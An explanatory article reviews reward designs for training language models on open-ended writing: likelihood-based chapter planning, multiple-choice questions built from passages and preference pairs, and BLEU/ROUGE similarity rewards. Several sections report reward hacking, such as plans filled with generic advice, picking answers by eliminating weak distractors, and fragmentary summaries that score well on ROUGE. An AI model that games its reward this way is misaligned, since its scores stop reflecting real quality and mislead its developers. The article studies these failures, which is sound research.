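The policy kept writing chains of thought when predicting the next chapter, unlike the policy in the Meta experiments on proofs, which stopped. In a later run on the same books with a modified reward, the reasoning shortened only from 832 tokens to 721.

The frozen generator is probably the main reason. Meta's policy also served as the scorer, so it could learn to predict the proofs without reasoning first. In next-chapter prediction, the policy can affect the chapter's probability only through the plan. The generator also receives only the plan, not the reasoning behind it, so a long chain of thought does not interfere with its predictions of easy tokens.

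Novels may also suit planning better than proofs do, because the relevant facts are scattered through thousands of tokens of notes and a plan can gather them just before the chapter begins.

### A plot supplied in advance

The synopsis already tells the policy what will happen. For one chapter of Liz Moore's novel *The God of the Woods*, one of the test books, the synopsis says that Peter tells Carl that his son is missing. In the novel, Carl gets this news by telephone and notices that Peter, a man he has hardly ever spoken to, is making the call himself. The policy can earn a reward by working out that there might be a phone call, or that Carl would be surprised to hear from Peter, without having to invent the missing boy.

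The reward tests how well a plan elaborates on the synopsis more than how inventive it is. The generator sees the synopsis whether or not it gets the plan, so the gain measures what the plan adds to the synopsis. An original twist will usually lower the reward, because the novelist almost certainly wrote something else.

Much of what the trained policy contributed was already in the notes. The share of three-word sequences in its reasoning that did not appear in the notes fell from 61% before training to 30% after. The overlap grew most with the character sheets. The policy seems to have learned to find useful facts and repeat them, which can help a small model that would otherwise overlook them.

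### What readers preferred

To test whether better prediction led to better chapters, Gurung and Lapata recruited people who work in creative writing. Each participant read the notes and two possible next chapters, then picked the better one for plot, characters, creativity, development, language and overall quality. Each comparison took about half an hour, so the samples were small. For each pair of methods, the researchers chose five chapters from each of the four test books and collected one judgement per chapter.

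The published percentages imply these counts for overall preference with the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Comparison | Wins for the first | Losses | Ties | Fitted preference for the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained plan against no plan | 13 | 4 | 3 | 76.5% |
| Trained plan against untrained plan | 11 | 6 | 3 | 64.7% |
| Untrained plan against no plan | 12 | 6 | 2 | 66.7% |
| Trained plan against supervised fine-tuning | 18 | 2 | 0 | 90.0% |

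The fitted preferences come from a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each method a strength and uses the strengths to predict how often one method will beat another. With only two methods, the prediction is the share of wins excluding ties, so 13 wins and 4 losses give 13 ÷ 17, or 76.5%. If we include ties in the total, the trained plan won 65% of its comparisons with no plan and 55% of those with an untrained plan.

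These samples support the first result only moderately. If readers had no preference, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 4 would occur about 5% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 11 to 6 would occur about a third of the time. The second comparison isolates the effect of training, because both methods write a plan, but its result is consistent with either a useful improvement or none. All the chapters came from four books, so a method that happened to suit one of them could have shifted the totals noticeably.

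Readers also often disagreed with each other. In a separate check, three people judged each of 20 pairs. Their agreement was 0.21 on overall quality and 0.06 on language, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Compared with no plan, the trained plan won 13 of 16 decided judgements on creativity and 12 of 15 on language, but only 9 of 17 on plot and 7 of 15 on characters. The plot result is surprising, since one would expect a plan to help most there. The synopsis probably explains it, because it gave every method the same events. The advantage in language is hard to trust because readers barely agreed about language.

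Supervised fine-tuning was a weak baseline. After the researchers trained the generator directly on the 1,004 chapters, its output became so repetitive that they had to cut some of it off before showing it to readers. Training on a much larger collection of novels might have made the comparison closer.

Trained plans helped less with a smaller model. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the trained plan beat using no plan by only 9 to 8. Its average gain on the test books was 0.09% for science fiction and slightly negative for fantasy, romance and historical fiction. With the larger model, the average gain was positive in all four genres, from 0.60% for historical fiction to 1.68% for science fiction.

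VR-CLI is based on the assumption that plans with a larger likelihood gain also lead to better chapters. Gurung and Lapata tested this on 60 pairs of chapters, 20 from each of the three comparisons that did not involve supervised fine-tuning. The rank correlation between likelihood gain and readers' preference was 0.33, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two always rise together. With 60 pairs, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.5. So the reward probably reflects quality to some extent, but it would often rank two chapters differently from a reader.

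All these comparisons were between chapters written by models. In early tests, readers almost always preferred the real chapter, so the researchers stopped including it.

### Plans that would fit any chapter

The paper's examples show how a poor plan can earn a high reward. In one chapter of Grady Hendrix's *Witchcraft for Wayward Girls*, girls in a home for unmarried mothers cast a spell that makes their doctor vomit. The untrained model summarised these events clearly, with a gain of 1.50%, enough for a reward of 0.9. The trained policy had a gain of 2.58%, enough for the maximum reward of 1. Its reasoning described the spell, but nine sentences in its final summary began with "The chapter ends with". These supposed endings included a reunion between a mother and her daughter, the end of the whole story and the satisfaction of its readers.

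A follow-up paper, *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata, December 2025), found that this problem was wider and that training with the original reward produced very repetitive reasoning. The policy learned to write generic advice, such as that the chapter is interesting, instead of predicting what would happen in it.

Generic advice can score well because the gain is averaged over the whole chapter. Suppose a specific plan correctly predicts that the scene will take place in a police cell. This might raise the log-probability of 40 tokens by 0.75 each, or 30 in total. In a chapter of 2,500 tokens, that is a gain of about 1.2%. A vague plan that shifts the generator's predictions slightly toward novelistic prose might raise the log-probability of every token by just 0.015. That adds up to 37.5, a gain of about 1.5%, although the plan contains no information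 about the story. The generator is a chat model, whose writing style differs from a novelist's, so there is probably some room for this kind of general correction.

A vague plan is also safer than a specific one. If a specific plan puts the scene in a police cell and the author set it in a kitchen, the plan makes the real chapter less probable. The thresholds increase the advantage of vague plans. A specific plan with an equal chance of gaining 2.5% or losing 0.5% gains 1% on average, but its average reward is only 0.5. A vague plan that always gains 1% earns 0.9.

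Gurung and colleagues point out that if generic advice improves the chapters, developers could put it in the prompt instead of training a planner to supply it.

### Subtracting the gain on another book

Their remedy is to test each plan on an unrelated chapter as well. The training code picks a random chapter from another book and measures how much the plan helps the generator predict it. The contrastive reward subtracts half of this gain:

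reward = gain on the real next chapter − 0.5 × gain on the random chapter

All the plans in a group are tested on the same random chapter, so none has an easier test than the others. The formula uses the gains directly, without thresholds.

In the police-cell example, the vague plan might help almost as much on a random chapter as on the real next chapter, with a gain of 1.4%. The specific plan might make a random chapter slightly harder to predict, with a gain of −0.2%, because it leads the generator to predict the wrong people and places.

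| Plan | Gain on the real chapter | Gain on the random chapter | Contrastive reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 − 0.7 = 0.8 |
| Specific | 1.2 | −0.2 | 1.2 + 0.1 = 1.3 |

The specific plan now scores higher than the vague one. The vague plan still gets some reward, because a weight of 0.5 removes only half the value of advice that helps every chapter equally.

The contrast can also reward a plan that is specific to the book but not to the chapter. A plan that only listed the main characters' names would raise the reward, because it would make a chapter from almost any other novel less probable. Gurung and colleagues considered taking the comparison chapter from the same book. That would push the policy to focus on the story's current events, but might also discourage it from mentioning true facts about characters who appear throughout the book.

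To measure the effect on variety, they calculated the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. Switching from the original reward to the contrastive one raised the ratio from 0.046 to 0.136 for the final plans, but only from 0.072 to 0.087 for the reasoning before them. The ratio tends to fall as texts get longer, so a change in the length of the plans could account for part of the difference.

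Two sample plans for a chapter of *The God of the Woods*, in which the police question a woman named Louise about a girl's disappearance, suggest that the improvement was real. The plan from the model trained with the original reward mentions the questioning, but then repeatedly describes the chapter as important and readers as eager to know what happens next. According to this plan, the chapter also reveals where the missing girl is. In the plan from the model trained with the contrastive reward, Louise answers the officer with sarcasm while worrying about her younger brother. This second plan still relies heavily on the notes, but a writer could use it.

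The evidence on chapter quality is weaker. People who work in creative writing again judged 20 pairs for each comparison. In the fitted rankings, the policy trained with the contrastive reward came first and the untrained model was well behind. LiteReason, the follow-up's main invention, ranked between them. It does some of its reasoning in internal vectors instead of words and used 193 tokens instead of 721. But readers did not compare chapters from the original reward with chapters from the contrastive one. The results therefore support training a planner but do not show that the contrastive term improved its chapters.

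Learning to plan chapters had almost no effect on other abilities. The trained policy scored 27.3% on a set of difficult arithmetic problems, the same as before training, and 78.8% on a broad knowledge test, up from 78.7%. This is reassuring for anyone who wants to add story planning to a general-purpose model, but there is no sign here that predicting fiction improves reasoning elsewhere.

### Likelihood rewards for other writing

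Gurung and Lapata's policy doesn't write the chapter, so the reward cannot directly improve its prose. *OPERA* applies a related reward to the policy's own writing. The policy produces a chain of thought and a full response, and the scorer measures how probable the reference response is given both. Each attempt's reward is the fraction of the other attempts it outscores, plus the reward for useful steps of reconsideration.

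The table gives scores for three versions of Qwen3-8B on four sets of writing tests graded by AI judges. All three had the same supervised fine-tuning, and two then had reinforcement learning.

| Test | Supervised fine-tuning only | With *OPERA*'s reward | With a rubric reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelloBench, completing texts | 38.7 | 38.9 | 32.5 |
| HelloBench, writing to instructions | 42.0 | 49.8 | 45.1 |
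| Creative Writing V3 | 71.9 | 72.9 | 71.5 |
| WritingBench | 76.6 | 78.2 | 76.4 |

The likelihood reward beat the rubric on every test, even though AI judges did the grading and might be expected to favour a policy trained on an AI judge's scores. But compared with supervised fine-tuning alone, it made a large difference on only one test.

*High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a policy to summarize what is known about a user, and the reward is the log-probability of a correct prediction about that user. The summaries came to focus on the user's activities and left out most of the information from other sources, because that information changed the prediction only slightly. A policy that plans the next chapter of a novel could similarly leave out a small detail that prepares for an event ten chapters later, because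 the detail affects few tokens in that chapter and so adds little to the reward.

Likelihood rewards may also struggle when a task has several correct answers. *SoftmaxGRPO* (Hernandez, Koo and colleagues, 2026) tested one, based partly on Gurung and Lapata's work, on Countdown puzzles, where the policy has to combine four numbers to reach a target. The likelihood reward raised accuracy only from 2.0% to 2.2%, while GRPO with a program that accepts any valid solution reached 57.7%. The paper also includes experiments on poetry but does not report results for the likelihood reward there.

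*Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation* (2025) also uses finished texts to teach planning. It starts from a good piece of writing and works backwards to a thought process that could have produced it. The policy can then learn from these examples of reasoning instead of having to discover useful plans by trial and error.

Other recent work on stories has used judges instead of likelihood. *POLARIS* (2026) trains a 9-billion-parameter model on 1,388 prompts paired with published short stories, and a leading AI model grades each attempt on 18 aspects of storytelling. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) trains a reward model that agrees with human judgements of creativity 68% of the time. Such rewards can be high for a good story that differs completely from the original, which is not possible with a likelihood reward. But they may misjudge the best writing. *Aligning Autoresearch*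 found that ready-made AI judges, and even rubrics generated for the task, underrated expert human writing relative to fluent prose from models. Gurung and Lapata's readers, by contrast, almost always preferred the human chapter.

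## Turning passages and paired responses into multiple-choice questions

With multiple-choice questions, the policy only has to pick a letter, so there is no need to compare its text with an author's. In *Golden Goose*, Lu, Acuna and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA made more than 700,000 training questions of this kind from worked solutions in mathematics, code and science. Other researchers have applied the format to pairs of responses, including creative writing. It rewards the policy only for recognising good text, not for writing it.

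### Hiding a step and inventing wrong ones

Lu and colleagues started with problems that reinforcement learning usually leaves out because no program can check the answers. They took proofs from a mathematics forum, explanations from university textbooks, and programming problems that had no test cases. Each problem became a question in four steps:

1. GPT-5 reads the problem and its solution, and picks several consecutive steps that matter to the argument.
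2. It replaces those steps with a gap. The removed text becomes the correct option.
3. It writes at least ten distractors, which should match the removed text in style and length but be wrong.
4. The policy sees the problem, the solution with its gap and a shuffled list of options. It reasons, names a letter and gets a match reward.

One of their examples comes from a chemistry textbook. Adding ammonia to copper sulfate solution produces a precipitate and a dark blue solution, and the student has to explain the reactions. The textbook's answer begins by saying that ammonia acts as a weak base and generates hydroxide ions, OH⁻. It then lists three equations, and GPT-5 hid the first. Four of the options were:

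| Option | Assessment |
|---|---|
| NH₃ + H₂O ⇌ NH₄⁺ + OH⁻ | Correct. Ammonia takes a hydrogen ion from water and leaves hydroxide. |
| NH₃ + OH⁻ ⇌ NH₂⁻ + H₂O | The equation balances, but it uses up hydroxide instead of producing it. |
| NH₃ → NH₄⁺ + e⁻ | There are three hydrogen atoms on the left and four on the right. |
| NH₃ + H₂O ⇌ NH₄⁺ + O²⁻ | There are five hydrogen atoms on the left and four on the right. |

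The policy can reject the last two options by counting atoms, which requires no knowledge of how ammonia behaves in water. Rejecting the second requires recognizing that the surrounding text needs a source of hydroxide. The question therefore tests some chemistry, but less than writing the missing equation would.

A distractor can also be a workable answer. In a programming example, the hidden line allocates memory for an array of five integers, and one distractor allocates space for five pointers instead. A pointer is at least as large as an integer on ordinary computers, so the program would waste some memory but still work. It would pass a set of test cases, but choosing that distractor in the multiple-choice question earns a reward of 0.

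This problem gets worse as the text gets more open-ended. Suppose we hide "a storm closed the coast road" in the paragraph about the bakery. "The owner bought a new coffee machine" is a fair distractor, because it doesn't explain why the shop sold *only* coffee. But "a flood ruined the salt pan" explains it as well as the storm does, so if both were options, the policy could only guess which one the author had chosen. Multiple choice limits the number of valid continuations only if the question writer leaves the other valid ones out of the options.

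### Why the questions have nine options

Lu and colleagues first considered leaving the gap open, so that the policy would write the missing steps and another model would compare them with the original. This is close to middle-segment prediction. They tried it on the mathematics questions with ProRL-1.5B-v2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model already trained extensively with reinforcement learning. On over 83% of the questions, all 16 of the model's attempts failed, leaving no successful attempt to reinforce. The model tended to solve the whole problem from the beginning instead of filling the gap as instructed.

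With three options, most questions were too easy. The model eliminated flawed options and chose whichever was left, without working out what belonged in the gap. With nine options, more than 70% of the questions produced a useful mixture of successes and failures. Checking eight distractors for flaws takes many more tokens than checking two, so elimination is less practical when response length is limited.

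Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, analysed this kind of shortcut. They call a reward spurious if the policy picks the right option after faulty reasoning. In their model, a policy whose reasoning has failed guesses at random with probability λ. Otherwise it goes by which option seems most plausible, and it picks the right one with probability s. With n options, its chance of a reward is

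(1 − λ)s + λ/n

Suppose λ is 0.5. If the distractors are weak and s is 0.8, the chance is 0.57 with three options and 0.46 with nine. If they are strong and s is 0.2, the chance is 0.27 with three options. Adding options reduces only the second term, so nine options with weak distractors can be worse than three with strong ones.

Guo and colleagues tested the effect of distractor quality by cutting MMLU-Pro questions to two options and varying which distractor they kept. After training, they tested the models on questions with all ten options.

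| Training questions | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Two options, weakest distractor | 49.4 | 39.9 |
| Two options, random distractor | 52.4 | 46.7 |
| Two options, strongest distractor | 53.2 | 47.0 |
| All ten options | 58.6 | 50.1 |

Weak distractors hurt the models trained on them, especially Qwen. These models soon answered many questions correctly every time, and their responses got shorter. However, the strongest distractors were only slightly better than random ones. Ten options were clearly better than two, but Guo and colleagues conclude that researchers overestimate the importance of the number of options. They found that models did best when training and test questions had the same number of options, which would explain part of the advantage of ten options here. Still, when they checked sampled responses, going from two options to ten cut spurious rewards from 24%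 to 10%.

They also built a method for strengthening distractors. It measures how often the policy wrongly picks each distractor, and replaces the least-picked one whenever the policy picks a newly written distractor more often. On five medical tests, Llama averaged 49.5 after training on the original exam questions. Removing the options from those questions raised the average to 50.5, but keeping the options and strengthening the distractors raised it to 51.9.

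The policy may choose a distractor because it is correct. In a check of 5,000 questions, the method had at some point proposed a correct answer as a distractor for 222, such as "thiamine" when the answer was vitamin B1. Guo and colleagues use a language model to catch such cases. It is fairly easy to tell that two names refer to the same vitamin, but harder to decide whether a flood would fit a story as well as a storm. A search for tempting distractors would keep finding options like the flood.

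### What the questions improved

*Golden Goose* was meant to help models that had stopped improving on existing problems. After ProRL-1.5B-v2 had trained for over 20,000 GPU hours on 136,000 checkable problems, only about a quarter of them still produced a mix of successes and failures. About 70% of the new questions did, which added more than 450,000 useful problems to the remaining 34,000 or so.

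Lu and colleagues trained the model for another 1,100 GPU hours, either on the old problems alone or with the new questions added. The table shows the change in points.

| Tests | Old problems only | With new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +0.63 | +2.71 |
| Code | +0.95 | +2.12 |
| Science | +0.13 | +3.48 |

They also compared this with RLVE, which uses hand-built programs to generate unlimited problems. RLVE was highly effective for mathematics but raised the science score by only 0.62 points. Programs that generate questions about medicine or economics are hard to write, whereas textbooks on those subjects already exist.

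The larger model in the experiments, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, stopped improving after about 300 steps on the old problems. This table gives its scores at that point and after further training.

| Tests | Before | Old problems only | With new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (six tests) | 71.7 | 70.4 | 73.8 |
| Code (six tests) | 53.5 | 53.9 | 55.7 |
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 64.4 | 62.9 | 66.8 |
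| Instruction following (IFEval) | 76.1 | 76.2 | 76.4 |
| Logic puzzles | 80.1 | 81.1 | 81.3 |

Lu and colleagues summarise this as an average gain of 2.27 points over the first three rows, against an average loss of 0.79 with the old problems. They also say that the gain on logic puzzles shows the model's reasoning had become more general, because the new questions contained no such puzzles. But the old problems did include logic puzzles, and produced nearly the same gain on their own. The run with the new questions also lasted 270 steps, compared with 156 for the run with only old problems, although the model in the shorter run had already begun to get worse at mathematics and science.

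The science result also needs some caution. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, so 3.48 points is about seven questions. It is also a multiple-choice test, so some of the gain may come from practice at choosing between options. The results on mathematics and code are better evidence of general improvement, because there the model has to produce its own answer.

The same problem affects a separate experiment on computer security, in which Lu and colleagues made 180,000 questions from ordinary web pages. GPT-5 first extracted or summarised a useful passage from each page, and the researchers removed questions that the policy always got right. After 100 training steps, Qwen3-4B-Instruct's average on three security tests rose from 74.6 to 79.0. Most of the increase came from one multiple-choice test, where its score rose by 10.4 points, compared with 2.3 and 0.7 on the other two.

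None of these tests required a model to write for a reader. IFEval comes closest because its prompts have the model write pieces of text, but it checks only whether the text follows instructions such as a minimum length. The new questions made almost no difference to IFEval scores.

### How much GPT-5 may have contributed

GPT-5 is much stronger than the models trained on its questions, and Lu and colleagues did not repeat the training with questions from a weaker model. Some of the improvement could therefore come from GPT-5's knowledge. The policy is never shown GPT-5's reasoning, but it does learn which of nine statements GPT-5 labeled correct. Choosing what to hide also takes skill, because filling the gap has to require reasoning.

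The source text also contributes a great deal of knowledge, and human authors didn't write all of it. Another language model wrote the programming solutions. For the security questions, GPT-5 was allowed to summarise the source, so the "original" passage may be in GPT-5's words.

Guo and colleagues tested part of this by having different models write the distractors. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 52.5 on the medical tests with distractors it wrote itself, and about 51.9 with distractors from each of four larger models, including one with 120 billion parameters. Qwen2-7B did about equally well with its own distractors (42.4) and with the best of the others (42.6). A distractor works when it matches a mistake the policy tends to make, and the policy itself is a good source of such mistakes.

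This makes it less likely that GPT-5's distractors were essential. Guo and colleagues did not test whether a small model could also choose what to hide, because medical examiners had already written the questions and correct answers. A small model might hide a trivial step, or hide so much that nobody could recover the missing text.

### One question in two languages

In *From Unverifiable Domain Text to Cross-Lingual RLVR via Code-Switched Task Synthesis*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b, an open model, to make masked-passage questions. To improve models in languages with little specialist text, they started with English documents on medicine and computer security and mixed another language into the questions.

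The question writer first picks a passage and copies out the part to hide. A program checks that the copied text occurs in the passage and replaces it with a gap, and then the writer adds eight distractors. Another model translates the passage and the options. Finally, the researchers may pair an English passage with Korean options, or the reverse. They may also replace phrases inside the passage with translations, so that the bakery's story would read "Last March a 폭풍 closed the coast road", with the Korean word for "storm". The correct option stays the same in every version.

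They trained SmolLM3-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, and tested it on security questions in Korean and English. Every reinforcement learning run included the same set of general problems.

| Training | Korean | English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1 | 61.1 |
| General problems only | 50.2 | 64.9 |
| With English questions | 54.6 | 67.0 |
| With Korean questions | 58.5 | 67.8 |
| With English and Korean questions, kept separate | 55.8 | 66.8 |
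| With mixed-language questions as well | 61.5 | 68.3 |

When the researchers repeated the training with three random seeds, the model trained on mixed questions still scored nearly three points higher than the one trained on Korean questions. Mixing languages inside the passage helped more than putting the options in another language. After training on the mixed questions, the model answered 35% of paired questions correctly in both languages, compared with 28% after training on English questions alone. Park and colleagues conclude that the mixture helps a model apply what it learned in English to a question in Korean.

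The effect was smaller elsewhere. Mixed questions beat the best alternative by 0.8 points in Swahili, 1.5 in Hindi and 1.2 in Japanese. On Korean medical questions, they led by 0.8 points for one model and 0.5 for another. The non-English security tests were machine translations.

Masked-passage training doesn't depend on GPT-5. The most relevant evidence is in the English column, where adding security questions written by an open model raised the score by about two points over general problems alone. But the model that wrote the questions was still 40 times the size of the policy, and all these tests were multiple choice.

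### Extracting a question with a short answer

A model can also turn documents into checkable problems by writing ordinary questions whose answers are in the text. *Webscale-RL* (Cen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Salesforce, does this with about a million pretraining documents, including web pages and encyclopedia articles.

GPT-4.1 discards pages that contain little but menus or that make no sense on their own. The pipeline picks up to three imagined readers for each remaining document, such as a doctor, a patient and a health journalist for a medical article. GPT-4.1 then writes questions that each reader might ask, with answers short enough to check, such as a date, a name or a brief phrase. A smaller model confirms that the document supports the answer and that the question doesn't give it away.

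The policy won't see the document, so the question has to supply the background. For a document about a bakery, the question might be: "A bakery buys all its salt from one place on the coast. The coast road closes for three days. Which product can it no longer make?" The answer is "bread".

This produced 1.2 million questions in more than nine subject areas, including some that are usually underrepresented in collections of checkable problems, such as commerce and everyday life. Cen and colleagues report that training on the questions matched continued pretraining on the source documents while using up to 100 times fewer tokens.

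*SPICE* needs no separate question writer. One model reads a document and writes a problem based on it, then tries to solve the problem without the document. Having the document while writing lets the model pose problems that it can't yet answer from memory. The answers are also based on the document rather than on the model's own output, which would otherwise train it on its own errors. Scores rose by 8.9% on mathematics tests and 9.8% on general reasoning. This is further evidence that a model can learn from questions about text without a stronger model to write them.

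A short-answer question has no options, so it can't be solved by elimination, but it can only test facts that fit into a few words. For example, a question about the bakery's paragraph whose answer is "bread" leaves out the dry joke in the paragraph's last three words. The answer to a masked-passage question can be a whole step of a proof or several sentences of an explanation, because the policy doesn't have to reproduce it.

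### Picking the better of two responses

Creative writing has no reasoning step to hide or fact to extract, so *Auditable-Choice Reframing Unlocks RL-Based Verification for Open-Ended Tasks* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) builds its questions from preference data, in which each prompt has one preferred and one rejected response. The paper was later revised under the title *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, and the method is called VMR-RLVR.

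The policy receives the prompt and both responses in random order. It reasons about which response is better and answers A or B. A program then compares the letter with the stored preference. The researchers used about 20,000 such pairs and left out those that the policy already judged correctly more than 85% of the time.

The letter can be checked exactly, but the stored answer is an earlier judgement of quality. The policy is predicting a preference, not hidden text as in the section's other questions, so any bias in the preference data becomes part of the answer key. Zhang and colleagues warn that the method could reinforce favoured styles, viewpoints or dialects.

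Training on choices alone made the policy's responses much shorter. To prevent this, the researchers mixed the choices with an equal amount of ordinary training, in which the policy wrote responses and a reward model scored them. Park and colleagues took a similar precaution by drawing 40% of their training problems from other tasks.

The main experiment used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. The table gives results from the revised paper and compares the mixture with training on the reward model alone.

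| Test | Before | Reward model only | Choices and reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 39.4 |
| MT-Bench | 7.3 | 7.9 | 8.4 |
| WildBench, creative tasks | 2.0 | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| Creative Writing V3 | 55.6 | 69.5 | 75.7 |
| Arena-Hard 2.0, creative writing | 2.5 | 4.8 | 6.2 |
| IFEval | 72.6 | 75.4 | 76.7 |
| LiveBench, instruction following | 73.1 | 74.4 | 75.7 |
| Average | 32.7 | 37.5 | 40.8 |

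The mixture did better on every test, although nearly half of its lead in the average comes from AlpacaEval 2. Its responses were about as long as those from reward-model training, so length alone doesn't explain the higher scores from the AI judges used in most of these tests.

The size of the benefit for creative writing is unclear. In the first version of the paper, the starting model scored 69.7 on Creative Writing V3, and reward-model training raised that to 74.2. In the revision, both scores are much lower but the mixture's score is the same, so its lead over reward-model training is 6.1 points instead of 1.4.

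The two training runs in the table also used different prompts. When Zhang and colleagues used the same prompts for both, the mixture's lead in average score fell from 3.3 points to 1.8. The smaller lead is a better estimate of what the choices added. Among other models, the mixture's lead over reward-model training was 2.3 points for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned to reason, but only 0.5 for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which had not.

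### Recognising good writing and producing it

Training a language model to choose the better response may also help it write better ones, because the same network does both tasks. To choose well, the model has to work out what the person wanted and which response provides it, and it could use the same reasoning before it writes. The improvement isn't guaranteed, since many people can tell a good novel from a bad one but can't write a novel themselves.

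Zhang and colleagues give an example that fits this explanation. The prompt is for a poem about missing classes that ends by asking for the money back. After reward-model training, the policy's plan includes a section on the financial cost. After training with choices, the plan instead includes a section on guilt and the passing of time, and builds towards the final question. The chains of thought also became shorter, averaging about 400 words instead of 550 on AlpacaEval 2, and contained more distinct reasoning steps per thousand words.

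A correct choice doesn't guarantee good reasoning, because a policy that guesses at random between two options earns the reward half the time. In one response, a policy trained only on choices compared two sets of instructions for making herb tea. It chose the first set in its reasoning and praised that set in its explanation, but gave B, the second set, as its final answer. If B was the stored preference, training would have reinforced the whole response, including the reasoning and explanation that contradicted the answer.

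Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the preference data would help without being turned into multiple-choice questions. They used direct preference optimization, which trains a model to make the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one. The average reached only 33.8, compared with 40.8 for the mixture. They take this as a sign that a model learns more from reasoning about the contrast than from imitating the preferred response. But the mixture also included practice at writing responses for a reward model to score, which on its own had raised the average to 37.5. The comparison would have been fairer if direct preference optimization had been combined with the same practice.

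The collapse in length is the strongest evidence against relying on recognition alone. A policy can keep earning rewards for its choices while its own writing deteriorates, because the reward doesn't depend on the writing. When the writing does improve on tests graded by AI judges, the policy may have learned what makes a response good, or it may have learned what judges tend to prefer, which is very close to what the choices trained it to predict. Human readers could help distinguish between these explanations, but the evidence for creative writing here comes from AI judges.

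## Scoring a response by its similarity to a reference text

A similarity reward scores the policy's own writing, unlike multiple-choice rewards and most probability rewards. The policy writes a complete response, and a program measures how closely it resembles a reference text for the same prompt. Training then makes the wording of the closest responses more likely. Researchers tried this on translations and summaries in 2016 and 2017, but the results were disappointing when people read the output. In 2025, researchers revived the idea to train models to follow instructions.

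### Counting shared words

BLEU, a measure devised for machine translation, counts how many of a response's word sequences also occur in the reference. It does this separately for single words and for runs of two, three and four words, which gives four fractions, p₁ to p₄:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The brevity penalty, BP, is 1 if the response is at least as long as the reference. Otherwise it is e^(1 − r/c), where r is the length of the reference and c is the length of the response. Without the penalty, a four-word response could get a perfect score if the same four words appeared in a row in the reference.

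ROUGE is a family of measures designed to score summaries by how much of the reference appears in the response. ROUGE-1 compares single words. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps. Researchers often report an F1 score, which balances the share of the reference that is matched against the share of the response that matches.

Suppose the reference is "a storm closed the coast road for three days". One response is a near-copy with a serious error, "a storm closed the coast road for three years". The other is a good paraphrase, "for three days bad weather shut the coast road".

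| | Near-copy | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Single words matched | 8 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Runs of two | 7 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Runs of three | 6 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
| Runs of four | 5 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| BLEU | 0.86 | 0 |
| BLEU, adding 1 to every count | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.89 | 0.33 |

The paraphrase gets a BLEU score of 0 because one of the four fractions is 0. A common form of smoothing avoids the zero by adding 1 to every count, but the false sentence still scores more than twice as high as the true one.

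Adding a second reference can raise the paraphrase's score. If "bad weather shut the coast road for three days" also counts as a reference, the paraphrase's BLEU score without smoothing rises from 0 to 0.75, while the near-copy's stays at 0.86.

Some researchers compare meanings instead. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures their similarity, s. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) gives no reward when s is at or below a threshold τ, and a reward of (s − τ) ÷ (1 − τ) when s is above it. This should score the paraphrase much higher than BLEU does. It might not lower the near-copy's score much, though, because a sentence with one wrong word can still have a vector very similar to the reference's.

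### Higher scores, unimpressed readers

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) first trained translation models in the usual way, by making the human translation more probable, and then refined them with reinforcement learning. BLEU works badly on single sentences, so the reward was a variant called GLEU. GLEU pools all runs of one to four words, calculates the share of the response's runs that match the reference and the share of the reference's runs that match the response, and takes the lower of the two. In the storm example, GLEU is 0.87 for the near-copy and 0.40 for the paraphrase.

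The refinement raised the average BLEU score of a single English-to-French model from 38.95 to 39.92, on a scale of 0 to 100. Combining eight refined models gave 41.16, compared with 40.35 for eight unrefined ones. But when people rated 500 translations on a scale of 0 to 6, the refined models averaged 4.44 and the unrefined ones 4.46. Human translations averaged 4.82. The researchers noted that the sample was small and the rise in BLEU modest, so raters could have missed a slight improvement. They still left reinforcement learning out of their experiments on Google's production data because they doubted its benefit.

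The damage was clearer in summarization. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained a model to summarize news articles with ROUGE-L as the reward. In each round, the model produced one summary by sampling and another by always taking its most probable word. Training reinforced the sampled summary if it scored higher than the other. For 100 articles, five people then rated each summary from 1 to 10.

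| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary next-word training | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward only | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both together | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Among the summarization models that Paulus and colleagues tested, the one with the best ROUGE scores wrote the least readable summaries. Its summary of a Formula 1 report broke down into fragments: "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." That summary had a ROUGE-1 score of 50.0, compared with 41.6 for the ordinary model's summary of the same article. Fragments like these can match words in the reference without forming sentences. When Paulus and colleagues tried a reward based on two-word sequences, the summaries almost always reached the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence.

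Adding ordinary next-word training to the reward fixed the prose, because that objective penalizes improbable word sequences. The Google researchers had also combined the two objectives, which may be why their translations did not get worse.

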